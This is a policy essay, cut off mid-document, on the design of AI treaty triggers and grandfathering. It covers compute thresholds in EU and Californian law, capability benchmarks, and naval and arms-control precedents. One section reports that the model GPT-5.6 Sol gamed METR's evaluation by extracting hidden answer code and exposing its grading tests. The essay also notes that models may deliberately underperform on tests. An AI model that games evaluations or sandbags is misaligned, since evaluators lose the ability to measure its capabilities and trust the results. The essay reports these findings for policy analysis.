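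Chip holdings rise more slowly because chips must be made, delivered and powered. The main distortion is stockpiling, which Chinese buyers did before American export controls. Drafters also need a common unit. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a limit in operations per second must specify the precision. A limit on the number of chips rewards replacing old chips with better ones. If a developer in one country rents chips in a second country from an owner in a third, drafters must also decide which country's total includes them.

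Revenue is the easiest of the four measures to audit, and nearly all companies already want more of it, so a treaty would add little to that incentive. But size tests encourage firms to bunch just below the threshold. French labour law imposes many extra duties on employers with 50 or more workers, and economists have found an unusually large number of French firms with 49. A more serious weakness for AI is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train one of the world's largest models and still count as small.

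### The compute lines in European and Californian law

Two laws already use compute thresholds. In both, a developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties, but the crossing does not start a new phase for everyone.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Act then treats it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

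A provider's duties can begin before it has trained the model. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a provider should estimate the total compute before starting its main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot get an exemption by promising to make the model safe.

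Counting intended runs lets regulators hear about a dangerous run while they can still act. But if crossing the threshold earned a status, this method would be even easier to abuse than counting unfinished runs.

The Commission lets providers choose their own method of estimation as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin. That may not matter much when the threshold triggers paperwork, but if it triggered a cap on every developer in the world, governments would fight over the margin. Drafters would therefore have to say in advance whether the trigger uses the central estimate or the top of the range.

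They would also have to say which operations count. The Commission generally includes whatever contributes to a model's capabilities, including the computing used to generate private synthetic training data. It excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discarded. It also excludes the original training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent and distil from it a model whose own count is 5 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. The developer might still have separate duties if it put the parent on the market.

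Dividing the work between companies creates another gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a second company could add 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding that share. If the first company had done the extra training itself, all of it would have counted towards the same model.

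California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

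| | Above 10²⁶ operations | Also above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| When releasing a model | Publish basic facts about it and its intended uses | Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Safety plan | No duty to publish one | Publish a plan, follow it and review it yearly |
| Models used inside the company | Report critical safety incidents | Also send the state regular summaries of the risks |

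Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

The revenue figure was partly a political compromise. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law's findings acknowledge that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that this may require further legislation.

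The two laws combine their tests in opposite ways. In Europe, either high compute or a designation is enough, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may still have its model designated, in which case bunching only delays its duties. In California, the full duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either threshold. Drafters who worry about bunching should make either test sufficient rather than require both, although letting a designation suffice gives considerable discretion to whoever makes it.

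### Looking for bunching below the lines

If developers were bunching, unusually many models would fall just below a line and few just above it, and this pattern would appear only after legislators had proposed the line. It would be hard to detect because developers seldom publish their training compute, and an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the line.

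DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, for example, fall below the European line on the estimates by Scher and colleagues given earlier. But DeepSeek had limited access to chips, and OpenAI built its model to run on modest hardware, so each had a reason to train at that scale regardless of the law. It is unclear whether any developer has reduced the size of a training run to avoid either line.

Developers at the frontier have little to gain from trimming a training run to stay below a compute threshold. A company that cut a planned run from 2 × 10²⁶ to 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would avoid California's reporting duties but lose half its training compute, and the maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Companies planning runs only slightly over a threshold have a better reason to trim them. A cap, or a long wait for approval, would make trimming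 worthwhile for many more, so even proof that no developer keeps runs just below a threshold today would be weak evidence of how developers would respond to a stricter rule.

### How better algorithms move a fixed line

A fixed compute threshold becomes looser as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. An unchanged threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore allows nine times as much effective training, meaning training measured by the compute the original methods would have needed for the same result.

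The compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time, but how fast is uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This is a yearly efficiency gain of 2.8 times, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain was about four times a year.

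| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective training admitted by a 10²⁵ line after two years | Where the line would have to be to prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²³ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost nine after two years, so a drafter cannot safely fix a single rate of decline in a treaty. The Epoch estimate is also based on models from 2012 to 2023. Since then, developers have gained much more from training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count either kind of computing.

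Somebody therefore has to revise the thresholds. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department has to consider how early a developer can know that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are sensible questions to ask about any trigger. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for an annual review by treaty members and another for revisions as often as every couple of months.

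The interval between cuts matters because a predictable cut is itself a limit announced in advance. If the threshold falls by two-thirds every January, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below it in December and far above it a few weeks later, so developers will hurry to finish by New Year. Spreading the same cut over six steps a year lowers the threshold by about 17 per cent each time, so developers gain much less by finishing before any one deadline.

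How drafters should revise a compute threshold also depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to stop models from reaching a fixed level of danger must lower its threshold as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models may have to raise it as leading companies train larger ones. The Commission defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and says that the level will change over time. California also wants its definitions to keep pace with the frontier. This approach spares smaller companies from duties written for the leaders, but it would be a poor basis for a cap, because a model dangerous enough to trigger the rule in 2027 would be just as dangerous in 2029, even if other models had overtaken it.

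### Why developers and testers dispute capability scores

Capability tests avoid this drift because they measure what a model can do, however its developer trained it. They have their own problems, as two results from 2026 show.

In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark them.

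METR normally marks cheating as failure. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded those attempts or accepted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

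Suppose an agreement began its next phase when any model reached 24 hours. METR's usual method would put GPT-5.6 Sol below that threshold, while either of the other two methods would put it above. Even the usual method's result is uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from well below 24 hours to well above. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, on the usual method, the model is roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The scoring rule could therefore also change which company appears to be ahead.

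Drafters could reasonably either count or ignore results that a model gets by cheating on the test. If they fear automated AI research, they have reason to ignore them, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. If they fear hacking, they have reason to count them, because finding a hidden flaw in the test is close to the ability they want to detect. Developers will want cheating to count if crossing the threshold earns them a status, and to be ignored if crossing brings a cap.

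METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. An agreement that relies on such tests therefore needs to name a body authorised to make that kind of judgement.

The body would also need secure access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

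The other example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same semi-private games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness lets every model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

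Under an agreement with a threshold of 80 per cent, Astra would have both crossed the threshold and fallen short of it on the same day, depending on the test setup. More reasoning effort would not have resolved the conflict, because Astra scored only 62.7 per cent under the standard harness even at the highest effort, compared with 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. A trigger that ranks developers, perhaps to divide up quotas, needs the equal comparison. A trigger meant to catch danger should use the strongest tools available, since nobody who misuses a model will choose weaker ones. The two scores are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that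 many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness.

The older model's score could also rise without any new training. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games once OpenAI switched on the two features. If the threshold had been 30 per cent, a model already in public use would have crossed it through a change of settings, with no training run for inspectors to stop. New models can make even bigger jumps. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent with Astra, so a threshold of 50 per cent would have seemed far off and then been passed by the next release.

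Drafters can reduce these disputes by fixing the tasks, tools, scoring and budget before anyone takes the test. But a fixed test becomes less useful over time. Astra scores close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, and developers who know the questions can train for them. A model may also score below its ability, either strategically or because its developer designed it to, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

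Passing a test does not prove that a model is dangerous either. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about biology but cannot help a novice make a weapon. They describe compute thresholds as an initial filter, with closer examination of the models above them. A phase trigger could work similarly. If any accepted scoring method put a model over the line, inspectors would examine it. The cap would begin only if every accepted method put the model over the line, or if the inspectors confirmed the danger. With the 24-hour line, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered an inspection but not a worldwide cap.

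### One developer's crossing or the whole field's

Whatever the trigger measures, drafters must decide whose results count. An individual trigger starts the next phase as soon as any one developer crosses the threshold, while a collective trigger depends on the field as a whole. Suppose the largest training runs of five developers, A to E, are 9, 6, 4, 3 and 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, respectively.

| Condition for a cap on everyone | Who could set it off alone | Who could prevent it |
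|---|---|---|
| Any run passes 10²⁷ | A most easily, with a run just over 11 per cent larger | All five together |
| Three developers each pass 10²⁷ | Nobody | Any three that stay below |
| The five largest runs total more than 3 × 10²⁷ | Any developer that adds over 7 × 10²⁶ to its largest run, most easily A | All five together |

Under the individual trigger, A chooses when to set it off. Whether A gains by doing so depends on the cap, so the same company can have a reason to rush or to delay. If the cap holds each developer to its own largest run, A can train a model of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and freeze B at 6 × 10²⁶, which widens A's lead from 1.5 times to 1.8 times. If the cap is 10²⁷ for everybody, the others can almost catch up, and A may prefer to stay just below the threshold for as long as it can.

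The three-developer rule takes that choice away from A, but it makes C the pivotal company, because A and B are likely to cross first. Under a common cap, C has a strong reason to rush, since crossing would halt two larger rivals. A and B would prefer to keep C below the line while they continue to grow, so the rule would reward them for holding C back, even though it looks neutral. They could refuse to rent C computing power, and their government could restrict its supply of chips.

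A could reach even a total on its own, by raising its largest run to just over 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Drafters should check whether one developer could do the same with any sum or average, particularly where one or two companies do most of the training. For capability triggers, they should also decide how to treat published models. If anyone who downloads a model counts as having its capability, a single developer could set off a three-developer trigger by publishing its model.

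Waiting for the field also carries a safety risk. If models above 10²⁷ FLOP are dangerous, the three-developer rule lets two developers build them before it restrains anyone. Drafters can address this by using both kinds of trigger. Each developer would become subject to inspections and safety duties as soon as it crossed the threshold, as in the European and Californian laws, but the shared cap would begin only when several had crossed. A then could not freeze its rivals with one large run, and inspectors could examine A's model without waiting for C to cross.

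## Deciding what those already past the line may keep

A developer that has crossed a threshold before a cap begins usually has other assets besides its released model, such as an unreleased model, thousands of chips or a half-built data centre. A grandfathering clause could cover all of these or only the released model. Drafters should consider each asset separately, because some exemptions would keep the developer's lead at its current size, while others would let it grow after the agreement begins.

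### Which holdings preserve a lead

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers that a computer needs to run it. Permission to keep selling access to a model is much narrower than permission to do anything with its weights.

| Holding | What the owner can do with it under a cap | Effect on a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Sell access to the version people already use | Mostly preserves it |
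| Unreleased model | Release it later, or use it privately for research | Can let it grow |
| Model weights | Adapt the model, or use its output to train others | Can let it grow |
| Chips | Train and run models until the chips wear out | Lets it grow unless the cap limits their use |
| Data centre under construction | Add computing power that did not exist before | Lets it grow |
| Training run in progress | Finish a model that did not exist before | Lets it grow once |

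A freeze on chip numbers lets the country with more chips pull further ahead in total computation each year, even though it looks as if it holds everyone in place. Suppose one country may keep 100,000 H100 chips and another 50,000. The ratio stays at two to one, but at half of peak speed the first country performs about 7.8 × 10²⁶ more operations than the second every year, enough for seven extra training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if the agreement also caps the size of each run, the first country can train more models or serve more users.

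Exempting only models released by a future date would encourage developers to rush releases. Exempting unreleased models as well would remove that pressure, but it would let developers keep models that no outsider has examined and use them to help build the next ones.

### Half-built battleships at the Washington conference

Diplomats had to sort finished from unfinished weapons in 1921, when the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). On 12 November Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop. Under the main terms, as reported by The Spectator (1921), the three powers would build no capital ships for ten years and give up 66, counting both old ships and those in their building programmes. Britain would keep 22, the United States 18 and Japan 10.

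Hughes based each country's share on the strength it already had. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, published by the US State Department, he wrote that the only alternative to competition was "stopping where we are". His experts measured strength in tons of capital ships and counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done on them. A ship that was 50 per cent complete counted as half a ship, according to a press report of the time in the archive of the National Library of New Zealand.

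Japan wanted slightly more than 60 per cent of the American total. Hughes replied that existing strength would give it nearer 50 per cent, and that he had proposed 60 to be generous. He thought that if each country could claim a larger share based on its needs, they would soon be competing again. Hughes was defending his own plan, and counting unfinished ships favoured the United States, which had a large building programme. But a count of ships still gave the delegates a firmer basis for negotiation than national needs.

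Under this method, a government got credit for an unfinished ship without being allowed to finish it. The United States' partly built ships raised its share, but Hughes still proposed scrapping nearly all of them.

The method led to a dispute over one Japanese battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it among the ships to scrap because Japan had launched but not completed it. Japanese newspapers answered that the navy had already commissioned it, or taken it into service. The history website Old Tokyo dates the commissioning to 24 October, nineteen days before the conference opened, but says the ship was still fitting out when the delegates met. Both can be true, since a navy can commission a ship while workers are still installing equipment. Japan had known about the conference since the summer, so it had time to hurry, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

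Japan refused to give up *Mutsu*. Navy General Board, a naval history website, describes the bargaining that followed. The original plan had left each power one recent ship: *Hood* for Britain, *Maryland* for the United States and *Nagato* for Japan. Keeping *Mutsu* would give Japan two ships that reflected the lessons of Jutland, the largest naval battle of the First World War. On 12 December Hughes said that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build too.

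Hughes first proposed to finish *Colorado* and *Washington*. Both were about 90 per cent complete, according to an official statement reprinted in the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*. He later replaced *Washington* with *West Virginia*, on the principle of finishing the ships that had already cost the most. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, objected that Britain had nothing comparable, because *Hood* was an older design that engineers had altered after Jutland. He asked for two ships of a huge new type, the G3. Hughes refused because they would have upset the balance between Britain and the United States, and on 14 December Balfour accepted two smaller ships.

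The final terms are in the treaty that the three powers signed with France and Italy on 6 February 1922, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| Country | Extra modern ships | Older ships given up in return | Capital ships afterwards, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* | *Settsu* | 301,320 |
| United States | *Colorado*, *West Virginia* | *North Dakota*, *Delaware* | 525,850 |
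| Britain | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* | 558,950 |

One disputed ship of 33,800 tons therefore led to four more. The American and British exchanges added about 135,200 tons of modern ships and removed 131,500 tons of old ones, so total tonnage hardly changed while the fleets became more powerful. The long-term ceilings also rose 5 per cent above what Hughes had proposed, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. Britain was the only one of the three to begin new capital ships during the ten-year holiday.

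Balfour also received credit for scrapping four G3s that had barely been started and on which Britain had spent very little. Navy General Board writes that historians agree Britain formalised the orders a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining counters, and that the Treasury never meant to pay for the ships. This may be too cynical about the Admiralty, which had designed them in detail.

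The treaty also restricted improvements to the ships that each navy kept. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but with a few named exceptions they could not change the side armour or main guns. Each navy could also convert two ships it would otherwise have had to scrap into aircraft carriers. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga* under this clause, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The drafters had wanted to avoid wasting the hulls and could hardly have known how important carriers would become.

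### A separate rule for unfinished work

An AI agreement that exempted "existing" data centres and models would invite many disputes like the one over the *Mutsu*. A data centre might have its walls and power connection but only 20,000 of its planned 100,000 chips. Its owner could call it 70 per cent complete based on money spent, while a rival could call it 20 per cent complete based on computing power. Drafters can avoid much of this disagreement by naming a milestone and the evidence for it, such as the number of chips installed and drawing power on the reference date.

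They can then decide separately whether unfinished work earns credit and whether its owner may complete it. Suppose a developer has finished 80 per cent of a 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Under Hughes's method, it would stop the run but count 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP towards its later allowance. The developer would lose less than a navy that scraps a battleship, because a saved copy of a partly trained model may already work well. The saved copy would also let the developer resume at once if the agreement collapsed, so inspectors would need to seal it or monitor its use.

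Letting the developer finish its training run would be simpler and less wasteful, but rivals would probably ask for the same. If two of them were each allowed a run of that size, the agreement would lead to three new frontier models when only one had been under way. The developers' ranking would stay roughly the same, but the danger would rise for everybody. Drafters who expect to make exceptions should therefore decide beforehand what a developer must give up in return, perhaps by requiring one that finishes a new data centre to shut down an equal amount of older capacity.

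Credit for unfinished data centres is as easy to abuse as credit for unfinished training runs, since a developer that learns of the rule early could order sites it never intends to build. Counting only installed chips would make such orders nearly worthless.

### What SALT I left free to improve

The Washington treaty limited the number of ships and the changes owners could make to them. Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers but did not restrict much of what the launchers held.

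The United States and the Soviet Union signed the five-year SALT I Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. They agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. Launchers already under construction could go ahead, so this agreement treated unfinished work more generously than Hughes had. For submarines, the parties counted launchers in service and under construction. A protocol set the Soviet starting figure at 740 launchers, which avoided a later argument over which half-built submarines to include.

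The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States accepted this partly because it led in an area the agreement did not limit. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement did not cover bombers or warhead numbers. Both sides could therefore fit existing missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets.

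*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month the SALT agreements were signed, estimated that MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100. Of the 1,000 missiles, 550 would carry three warheads each and 450 would carry one, so the number of warheads would rise without any change in the number of launchers.

The notes also acknowledged that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers. Freezing their number therefore constrained it little but stopped a Soviet programme that had been growing quickly. However, the notes conceded that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more either.

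The American lead in MIRVs did not last. The parties could modernise launchers within set dimensions, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and later in the 1970s the Soviet Union put larger missiles, some carrying six or more warheads, into modified silos. Its advantage in launchers therefore mattered far more once it had mastered MIRVs.

A freeze on the number of data centres would leave the same gap as a freeze on the number of chips, because owners could replace every chip inside with a better one. A cap on the largest training run would leave developers free to improve their algorithms, their data and the computing they use after the main run. Drafters cannot freeze all of these, and they want some improvements, such as better safety methods. But for each limit, they should ask who is best placed to improve what it leaves unrestricted. If that is today's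 leader, its lead may grow even though everyone complies.

### Why old power plants stayed open

When a rule exempts existing things but makes replacing them expensive, owners have a reason to keep the old ones going. American air-pollution law has the longest record of this. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) explains that the 1970 Act exempted existing industrial plants, most notably coal-fired power stations, from federal limits on some of the most common and harmful pollutants. Under New Source Review, which Congress added in 1977, new plants must install modern pollution controls, but old plants must do so only if their owners make a major modification.

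Congress had reasons to spare old plants. Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, reports the argument that democratic governments should not change the rules halfway through, and that it is cheaper to fit controls while building a plant than to add them later. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that sparing old plants reduced political opposition, but points out that there was no health or scientific reason to treat them differently, since pollution does the same harm whatever the plant's age.

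Many old plants were still running decades later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2012 that fossil-fuel generating units that had started up in or before 1978 produced 45 per cent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from fossil-fuel generation. They emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units for the same amount of electricity. These figures don't show how many old plants would have closed without the exemption.

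Statistical studies come closer to answering that. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) studied 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983. They estimated that stricter regulation of new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by a little over three years, but found no significant effect on total emissions. In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) studied individual coal boilers and assembled data on each state's sulphur dioxide rules, because a boiler exempt from the federal requirement may still face a strict state one. They found that the federal exemption made old boilers less likely to retire.

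Even a small change in the yearly chance of retirement adds up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 per cent of the remaining old boilers are retired each year without an exemption and 2 per cent with one. After 30 years, about 40 per cent would remain without the exemption and about 55 per cent with it.

Owners lose the exemption when they upgrade a plant, and this threat seems to have discouraged investment in old plants without making them cleaner. From 1999 the government sued several utilities for modifying old plants without the required permits. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram compared plants that were vulnerable to this tougher enforcement with others. They found that owners of the vulnerable plants cut their capital spending, but found no clear effect on emissions.

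The effect does not appear everywhere. Arik Levinson compared printing and paint factories in states that exempted existing plants with those in states that did not, and found no significant difference in the age of their equipment. An exemption probably matters most when equipment lasts for decades and controls on new equipment are expensive, as with coal boilers.

By that standard, an exemption is unlikely to keep AI models in use for long, because better ones soon replace them. But if a cap stopped developers from training replacements, customers might keep using models from before the agreement for years, including ones with poor safeguards. Data centres are more like power plants. Their buildings and electricity connections can last for decades, and an exempt site would become more valuable if new ones needed inspections and permits.

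### Extra time and open-ended exemptions in the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act gives some older products a fixed amount of extra time to comply and exempts others until their design changes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved several of the dates.

| Product | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
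| High-risk systems in fields such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The two dates above | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must meet the marking duty by 2 December 2026 |

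The deadline for general-purpose models did not change in 2026, and all providers face the same duties after it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A developer with an unreleased model or an unfinished training run on 2 August 2025 therefore had nothing to comply with yet, but got no extra time.

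The exemption for high-risk systems has no end date for private users, and according to the amending regulation, selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to qualify. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment system on 1 December 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that sells its first unit two days later must meet them all. Selling one unit costs very little, so any company with a nearly finished system has a strong reason to sell one in time.

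The change of date made this exemption larger. The original cutoff for systems in fields such as recruitment was 2 August 2026, and the amendment postponed it by 16 months, six days before it was due. Systems that first reach the market in those months would have had to comply under the old timetable, but are now exempt until their makers redesign them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU (2026). The EU said it delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair reason to postpone the duties, but it doesn't explain why systems sold during the delay should stay exempt once the standards exist. The EU could have postponed the duties and kept the old cutoff for the exemption.

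Ending the exemption after a "significant" design change could also repeat the power-plant problem. A company that finds a flaw in an exempt system may hesitate to fix it thoroughly if that would trigger the full requirements. Software makers update their products constantly, so they will face this decision more often than power-plant owners do. A drafter can reduce the harm by stating that security fixes and safety improvements never end an exemption, though companies will then try to describe other upgrades as safety improvements.

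### Choosing the terms of an exemption

Drafters can choose among five main sets of terms, or combine them.

| Terms | What they offer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Gives leaders the strongest reason to sign | Largest reward for rushing, and lasting lock-in |
| Exemption with an end date | Gives owners time to adapt and limits lock-in | Owners lobby for an extension |
| Exemption lost on upgrade | Lets old holdings fade out as owners replace them | Owners delay upgrades, including useful ones |
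| Use without further development | Protects current users | Inspectors must tell use from development |
| Later acts add nothing to a claim | Stops people building a case for a larger share | Leaves the activity itself unrestricted |

A permanent exemption, like the NPT's permanent status for five nuclear powers, makes V in the drafter's inequality as large as it can be. An end date reduces V by an amount that depends on when the benefit arrives. For the earlier developer, qualifying was worth 100, and rushing added 40 percentage points to its chance of qualifying at a cost of 25. If the benefit were spread evenly over ten years, a two-year exemption would be worth 20, and the gain from rushing would be 8, well below the cost. But models lose their advantage quickly, so the benefit might be 60 in the first year, 25 in the second and 15 in total after that. A two-year exemption would then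 be worth 85, the gain would be 34, and the developer would still rush. The drafter would have to cut the exemption to one year to bring the gain down to 24, just below the cost.

The end date must also be believable. Holders of an exemption have a lot to gain from extending it, while everyone else gains only a little each from ending it. Hsu describes grandfathering under New Source Review as an invitation to rent-seeking, which means spending money on lawyers and lobbying to win or keep a privilege. An agreement can make an extension harder by requiring every party to approve it, so that the exemption expires on schedule if any party objects.

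Letting people use a model but not develop it further seems to suit released models, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current systems. But a developer could use an exempt model to develop new ones, for example by having it write its successor's code or generate training data for other models. The same chips can also run a model one day and train one the next. A workable clause would let customers use the model but forbid its owner to use it for research on new models, and inspectors would need access to the owner's internal records to check. The agreement should also let the owner repair the model, since freezing it completely would leave known security holes open.

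The Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, has a different kind of rule. Seven of the countries that signed it claim parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlap. Other countries recognise none of them, while the United States and Russia maintain a basis for claims of their own, according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. Article IV, in the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1961), leaves these disputes unresolved and provides that nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support a claim to territory. A country can build a research station, for example, but doing so does not strengthen its legal position. The article also bars countries from making new claims or enlarging old ones.

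An AI agreement could state that no chip bought, data centre built or model trained after the reference date will count towards a larger allowance, now or in any later negotiation. This goes further than a past reference date for a single rule, because it also covers allowances nobody has proposed yet. Governments could adopt it early, while they still disagree about what each should be allowed. It is also firmer than the control dates that American fisheries managers announce, which only warn that later activity may not count.

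The rule affects AI less than territory, though. A research station gives a country little control over the land around it, but a new data centre makes its owner more capable whether or not anyone recognises a claim. A country that kept building would be stronger if the talks failed, which would help it to bargain, as in the climate model by Beccherle and Tirole. The Antarctic rule also applies only while the treaty is in force, so a country that expects the treaty to end has a reason to keep building. For AI, the rule would work best alongside a limit on the activity itself.

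The best terms depend on what is being kept. A drafter could let a released model stay in use, without further development, until a date that gives customers time to switch. An unreleased model could receive the same terms if its developer declares it by a deadline and lets inspectors test it. Owners could keep the chips they have, but the Antarctic rule would apply to any they add, and the agreement would limit the replacement of old chips with faster ones. The owner of a half-built data centre could finish it only by closing equal capacity elsewhere. A developer would have to stop a training run in progress and would receive credit for the operations already performed, unless the parties had named the run in the agreement and settled what the developer's rivals would receive in return.

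## Terms for those behind the line

An agreement can fail even if its terms let nobody gain by hurrying, because the countries left behind can refuse those terms and keep building outside the agreement.

A follower has reason to join only if it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside it. Suppose, with invented figures, that catching up would be worth 100 to a country, and trailing without an agreement would be worth 20. If the country sees a 30 per cent chance of catching up, staying out is worth 44. Suppose also that an agreement that holds it in second place but makes a disaster less likely is worth 35. The country then refuses to join. Moving the reference date into the past changes none of these numbers. The drafter has to raise the 35 by offering better terms, or lower the 44 by making it less attractive to stay out.

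### What the non-nuclear countries wanted in return

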